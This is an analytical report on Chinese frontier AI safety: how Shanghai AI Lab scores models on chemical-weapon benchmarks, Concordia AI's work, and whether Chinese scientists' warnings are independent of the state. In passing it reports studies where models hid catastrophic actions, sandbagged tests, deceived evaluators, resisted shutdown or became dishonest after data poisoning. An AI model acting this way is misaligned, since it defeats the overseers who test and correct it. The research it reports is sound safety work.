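The chemical tests show how the lab uses exam questions to assign a coloured zone. Chen and colleagues used five existing question sets to measure the threat that a person without a large laboratory uses a model to learn how to obtain a known chemical weapon. Three sets test knowledge of weapons-related chemistry, knowledge of chemical toxicity and safety, and the ability to predict whether a molecule is toxic. The other two measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request.

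Every model outscored the human experts on the 408 weapons-related questions. The experts scored 43.3%, but there were only two of them, and they worked without outside resources. Meta's Llama-3.1-8b had the lowest score of any model, 53.2%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4%. Refusal rates varied much more than scores. In one of the two sets, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b refused 1.3% of harmful questions, DeepSeek-V3 refused 3.3% and Llama-3.1-8b refused 92.7%.

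The safety score is the average of five percentages: the share of wrong answers on each of three knowledge tests and the refusal rate on each of two other tests. A higher score is safer. Chen and colleagues set the yellow line at the score a model with expert knowledge and acceptable safeguards would get. The human experts got 56.7% of the weapons questions wrong. The researchers assumed that an expert would get 20% wrong on each of the other two knowledge tests, and they required refusal rates of at least 80%. The average of 56.7, 20, 20, 80 and 80 is 51.3, and a model that scores lower has crossed the line.

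Applied to the published results, this formula gives 34.9 for DeepSeek-V3, 48.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode and 51.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Only Llama-3.1-8b, one of the least capable models in the group, is on the safe side, with 68.1.

Under the formula, a model that answered every knowledge question correctly would get zero for three of the five parts, so its average could not exceed 40 even if it refused every harmful request. As models learn more chemistry, they will all cross the line, however good their safeguards are. That is defensible for a warning about ability, but it gives developers little reward for better refusals.

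The official conclusion was more cautious than these scores suggest. Chen and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and called the line a preliminary reference that needs proper threat modelling to support it.

Their caution is justified, because the tests could overstate or understate the risk. A real attacker doesn't face multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite found that a range of models gave people no significant help beyond what they could find online, even though GPT-4 answered 60 to 75% of questions from the same weapons benchmark correctly. On the other hand, a determined attacker would try to draw out the models' full abilities, and the lab made little effort to do so. It also ran no comprehensive trials with human volunteers and left out AI that automates biological experiments or works with specialised biological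 tools.

These limits also affect the headline result that no model crossed a red line. A red line is a real-world outcome, and a benchmark can only measure abilities that might lead to it, so the result is as much a judgement about threat scenarios as a test result.

### The 2026 update

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) was updated to version 1.5 in February 2026. The new version covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and added experiments in five of the seven areas. It did not update the biological and chemical tests, where the first verdict had been the least certain.

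Several of the new results concern how safe behaviour breaks down. Contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data made models dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Agents that built up their own memories and tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. A new training method made models harder to persuade, reducing shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. The researchers also observed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and saw no clear decline in safety.

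In cyber offence, the models solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning. The lab considered only models available by 31 January 2026, so that finding is already old. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Version 1.5 gives much more space to fixes than the first report did, and work on fixes is easy to reconcile with the government's "first task" of promoting innovation.

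### Concordia AI's status and choice of subjects

Concordia AI describes itself as a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Brian Tse, the first author, is Concordia's chief executive (The Cognitive Revolution, *Chinese AI*). Kwan Yee Ng, who also works there, used the same term in a talk to foreign researchers (Ng, 2024, *AI Policy in China*). In October 2023 the organisation was still called Concordia Consulting (*New report on the state of AI safety in China*).

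Concordia is a social enterprise, a business with a social purpose that can be funded by fees, donations or both. The label therefore doesn't show who pays for its work, and its claim to independence depends partly on that. Its visible links to the state are partnerships. It wrote the risk framework with a state-backed laboratory, and it holds a safety forum at WAIC, a government-run conference. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan spoke at the forum in 2026 alongside the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These partnerships do not make Concordia a state body, though it could hardly maintain them if officials objected.

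Its latest framework, from November 2026, is joint work with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and adapts version 2.0 of the lab's framework to open-weight models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or recall it, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want the early-warning tests to trigger sooner for open models than for closed ones.

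Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add it if new evidence calls for it. The omission is debatable. They also stress that nobody can recall an open model, which would matter a great deal if the model copied itself or resisted shutdown. Z.AI releases open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

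### Counting safety papers

Concordia AI also tracks what other Chinese researchers study. Its 2024 report *The State of AI Safety in China* found an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Topics included making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking and self-awareness.

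The count depends on how Concordia defines "frontier" safety and doesn't measure quality or funding, but a second measure suggests the same thing. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentions a database of more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutes that had published frontier safety tests.

The papers that Concordia AI picked out from early 2025 show more clearly who does this work. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both CnAISDA members, ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 models in settings such as war and pandemics. Many models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them, and those with stronger reasoning were often riskier. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied whether people could supervise a superhuman AI by judging critiques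 of its critiques. People found this easier than judging the answers directly, but current models were poor at it. Alibaba researchers used debates between two strong models to help a weaker one supervise them. Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University worked on blocking "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

University researchers wrote most of these papers, some with companies. Interpretability, another subject in the selection, overlaps with TC260's request for research on explainability. But supervising stronger models with weaker ones, a problem OpenAI popularized in 2023, had no equivalent in the government's 2024 framework. At least some of these researchers seem to have taken their questions from the international literature.

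### Which way influence runs

The same is true of Shanghai AI Lab, as its own papers show. Yang and colleagues took their red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements. The list, from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, covers autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The researchers presented the yellow line as an extension of Anthropic's September 2023 responsible scaling policy. For the 2025 tests, the lab used software from Britain's AI safety institute and mostly foreign benchmarks. The choice of risks also differs from what the CAC enforces most strictly. None of the seven areas covers politically sensitive output, and the nearest, persuasion, concerns how far a model can shift opinions by unfair means.

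TC260's first framework mentioned AI that copies itself and seeks power in September 2024, three months before the AI-45° paper. Its draft standards plan of January 2025 already covered loss of control, alignment and agent safety, according to Concordia AI, and proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control. Both documents came before the lab's tests, so the lab did not introduce the government to these risks.

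Shanghai AI Lab was ahead of the government's framework on the details. The lab tested models for "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test, in July 2025. Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 15 September (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). The framework did not list models that deceive their evaluators until version 3.0, fourteen months after the lab's tests.

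Both sides read the same foreign work, so being earlier does not prove influence. In a commentary on TC260's first framework, experts at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, quoted Geoffrey Hinton and a later IDAIS meeting in Venice. The industry reports that TC260 used for version 3.0 are probably another shared source.

The clearer connection is through people. The AI-45° paper has four authors, including Zhou and Wang Yingchun, who explained version 2.0 on the CAC's website. In March 2026, at the first meeting of the TC260 standards group he chairs, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI. Both ideas fit the lab's existing work.

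The state's influence on Shanghai AI Lab is harder to see in the papers because it comes earlier, when officials decide that the lab should exist, who should run it and which tasks count as strategic. Within those limits the safety researchers appear to choose their own methods and most of their topics. The standard for grading AI risks that TC260 began to prepare in September 2025 will be a good test of whether the lab also influences the state. If the standard contains numerical warning lines like the lab's, the lab will have helped to set rules for the companies whose models it tests.

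## What Chinese scientists say, what the state says, and how Western observers judge their independence

Most of the Chinese scientists who warn publicly about advanced AI hold posts that the state gave them or could take away. Foreign observers therefore have to work out whether a warning is the scientist's own view, the government's, or both. Useful evidence includes whether the scientist spoke before the state did, says the same things at home as abroad, and has ever contradicted an official position.

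### Six figures and their posts

| Person | Main posts | Other links to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Heads Tsinghua's AI school and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping in 2024 |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |
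| Fu Ying | Heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Lab | Chairs a TC260 standards group |
| Huang Tiejun | Professor at Peking University, chairman of BAAI | BAAI is a state-backed laboratory |

Singer and colleagues, who profile the first four, explain that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China and advise senior leaders. These posts therefore give the scientists access to officials, which they could lose.

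### What they have signed and said

In May 2023, Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng had also signed an open letter that March calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a Californian organisation, has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity.

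Yao is one of the main conveners of the IDAIS meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In October 2023 the participants wrote in Oxford that the world needed coordinated action on safety research and governance to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity. They agreed on red lines in Beijing the following March and met again in Venice later that year. Xue signed two of the three statements IDAIS had issued by June 2025. He and Yao also helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

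Yao gave his bluntest warning in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In July 2026, at CnAISDA's workshop, he sorted the risks of frontier AI into misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. The account from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does not define these categories. "Cognitive erosion" presumably means that people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability or the habit of thinking for themselves.

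Zeng has been just as direct. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. In a 2024 interview, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

The other three have said less about extinction. Fu led work in 2019 on AI principles that included safety and controllability, and she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Zhou mostly makes his case through his laboratory's tests and the AI-45° Law. Huang has the longest record of the six. He published an article on advanced AI in 2015, three years before BAAI existed, according to *What do Chinese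 scientists think about risks from AI?*

### Did they speak before the state?

Yao and Zeng can clearly be distinguished from the state on extinction, but it is harder to separate the scientists from the state on human control of AI in general. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic risks to the late 2010s, and find that it first appeared significantly in policy in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. Xue chaired the advisory body that published those norms, so he was speaking both as a scientist and for the state.

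Officials also discussed controlling AI in 2023. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke of extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to stop it at critical moments. That November, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm.

Chinese diplomats were much less receptive when the subject came up with the United States. The two governments held their first AI talks in Switzerland in 2024, the same year Yao gave his warning about a new species. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that foreign ministry officials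 led the delegation instead of technical experts, which may partly explain the response.

The leadership came closer to the scientists' position only in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum on the conference that Xi's speech in Shanghai that July contained his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. In November, three and a half years after Zeng signed the extinction statement, writers for *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, reported signs that frontier models were already escaping human constraints. They added that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival.

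This order of events makes it unlikely that Yao and Zeng took their views from the government. It doesn't show that the government took its views from them, because AI models also became much more capable over the same period. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the official change largely to the technology, and partly to groups in China that raised the issue and had some success with leaders.

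### Do they say the same at home as abroad?

Yao does best on this test because he gave his most alarming speech in Shanghai, at a government-run conference. Xue has also worked on the subject in both settings. He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good.

Zeng's case is less clear. He made several of his starkest remarks to foreign or international audiences. In China, he co-led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. According to Concordia AI, about 40 experts contributed to the report, which proposed a framework for managing frontier risks with the UN at its centre. The report covers much the same subject as his foreign speeches, but the CAC organises the conference and the UN is Beijing's preferred forum.

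Yao's language has become more moderate, and one of his 2026 categories fits a theme the Party was promoting that week. Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech. She reads it as widening "human control" to include preserving human judgement. Two days after the essay appeared, Yao named cognitive erosion as a major risk. He may have reached the idea independently, as many Western researchers have, but a listener could no longer tell his agenda from the Party's by the headings alone.

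### The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Elon Musk and Sam Altman said they agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his statement as a reply to the calls for a slowdown.

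Besides a slowdown, Amodei wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, but also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xinhua's report leaves out the chip restrictions. Guo's answer mentioned neither the chips nor the slowdown, so he may have been objecting mainly to the restrictions, and Beijing might consider a slowdown without them. Or Beijing may simply not want to slow down.

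The American government didn't want a slowdown either. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two governments then set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to slow AI development.

In October, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley. Politico reported the trip on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises its account. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown.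 Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did.

The Americans' question matters because many people in the United States assume the answer is no. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes often hearing the argument that America can't slow down because it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. Evidence that Chinese developers might agree to a joint slowdown would undermine this argument.

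The meetings are still weak evidence that Concordia broke with the government. Tse and Ng discussed a coordinated slowdown, but Maxwell doesn't report that they endorsed one, and Guo had not explicitly ruled it out. In Shanghai in July, Tse had instead talked to Sixth Tone about cybersecurity and the fear that misuse was developing faster than defences, but that was a single interview, given before Amodei's essay. Tse and Ng also run an organisation that calls itself independent, so their willingness to discuss a slowdown is little evidence of what a dean at Tsinghua could do.

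None of the six figures in the table appears to have responded publicly to the September proposals. Of the six, Zeng probably came closest to opposing official policy when he signed the 2023 pause letter. China has always wanted rapid AI development, but in March 2023 it had no stated position on a pause for him to contradict. Yao's 2024 warning conflicted with what Chinese diplomats were telling the Americans in private, though he may not have known what they had said.

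### Why silence is hard to interpret

A scientist who stayed quiet in September may have agreed with the foreign ministry, disagreed but been afraid to say so, or preferred to raise her disagreement privately with officials she already advised. Her silence would look the same in each case, so it gives observers almost no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Fear is a realistic explanation. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, where Yao, Xue and Fu also work. Lao criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Wang also reports that censors removed articles that urged the government to allow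 foreign AI tools or expressed concern that China was becoming an "AI island".

China has no general ban on criticizing AI. Wang notes that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they frame their concerns as responsible governance. Yao's speech shows that a famous scientist could discuss human extinction in 2024 without obvious punishment. Lao and the censored writers, by contrast, had objected to something the state was doing. Officials could see a call for Chinese companies to slow down as either advice about a shared danger or opposition to industrial policy. Few scientists would want to take that risk, particularly in the week when the foreign ministry was denouncing fearmongering.

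Scientists' agreement with the government has also become harder to interpret. Xi's July speech gave political protection to warnings about loss of control, so such warnings are now weak evidence of what the speaker believes. The statements from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence because the scientists made them before they had that protection.

### A seat at the table

Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are sincere but that the government supports them mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions of AI. There is good evidence for both claims. The experts spoke out before the government supported their network, and that network has since represented China abroad without testing models or restricting companies at home. If the government had mainly been motivated by fear of catastrophe, it would more likely have started by inspecting its own developers.

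Singer and colleagues wrote this in June 2025, and some later evidence points the other way. Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina's forum that Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech. Those audiences were mainly domestic, so a wish to impress foreigners does not explain these remarks well. Lu argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it seriously as the models approached the frontier.

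Xi may not mean the same thing as the scientists. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as international safety researchers use the term, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

### A real community with little authority

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) focuses more on the scientists' power than on their sincerity. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, describes China's main debate as one between control and speed. The state security ministry and the CAC want to control information and society, while the NDRC and MIIT want rapid adoption, with targets for AI agent and smart device use of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. People who worry about frontier risks form a third, smaller group with much less institutional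 authority than either of the others.

Lee argues that the rules on political content worry Chinese developers more than possible future dangerous capabilities. Companies' behaviour supports her. Zhipu wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, but it also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Nobody in the safety community seems to have been able to stop this plan.

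Lee's division is too neat in places, as she partly concedes. She puts the CAC on the control side, but it also supervises the committee whose latest framework covers models that deceive evaluators and resist shutdown. Formal authority is also a poor measure of the influence of people like Zhou and Xue, because they work by persuading the officials who hold it. Even so, the scientists' ideas have gone furthest in voluntary guidance, where they burden developers least. This fits Lee's account better than a more optimistic one.

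### Signals worth building on

MIRI is the most hopeful about cooperation. Its memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements by Xi, Premier Li Qiang, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The argument depends on the number and rank of the speakers. Ding, for example, warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries could lead to an obvious disaster that everyone had ignored. Leaders who have repeatedly said such things in public would find it somewhat awkward to refuse all talks on AI.

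However, the memo selects promising signals and leaves out the foreign ministry's remark of the previous month. Most of the officials it quotes ask for global rules, usually through the UN, and none offers to slow Chinese development. The *Qiushi* article does not call for a slowdown either, although jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the wider belief that Chinese and Western views are converging. Its examples of this belief include a claim by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that China cares about "the same safety risks as us".

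MIRI's evidence justifies asking Beijing for specific commitments, such as joint tests of whether models resist shutdown, but it is too weak to predict how Beijing would respond.

### Is safety talk a diplomatic tool?

Some critics suspect that Beijing talks about safety for reasons other than safety. ChinaFile describes a concern that China will use AI talks as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The best evidence is the 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation did turn to export controls. Lu is milder, pointing out that China's leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share international concerns, particularly in countries where they want people to adopt Chinese AI. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Wang warns American negotiators that Beijing counts regime security as a core part of AI safety.

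The American and Chinese governments doubt each other's motives. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which suggests that narrow agreements are possible despite this distrust.

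There is much less support for the idea that China promotes safety to slow its rivals. In September 2026 the heads of leading American laboratories said they wanted to slow down, and a government with that aim would have had good reason to encourage them. Beijing instead accused them of fearmongering. Amodei also wanted China to slow down and the chip restrictions to stay in place, so his proposal had drawbacks for Beijing. But a government trying to slow its rivals could have praised the proposed American slowdown and ignored the rest.

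The state and the scientists it supports also have different motives. Even if Beijing uses safety talks to complain about chips, Yao may still believe that AI could eliminate humanity, and the government may find him useful because foreigners believe him.

### What American restrictions do to the contacts

US export policy takes little account of these distinctions. BAAI's place on the Entity List affects the whole academy, including any safety research. Its chairman, Huang, was writing about advanced AI long before most officials were interested in it. Several Chinese panellists first publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at the academy's June 2024 conference, in response to the American physicist Max Tegmark.

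Concordia AI could still brief OpenAI's staff in person in October 2026. But Concordia is mainly a convener, and the large Chinese laboratories with the models and computing power for joint technical work are mostly state-backed or commercial. Regardless of whether it thought Huang was sincere, an American company that wanted to run a shutdown test with BAAI would have to consult its export lawyers first.
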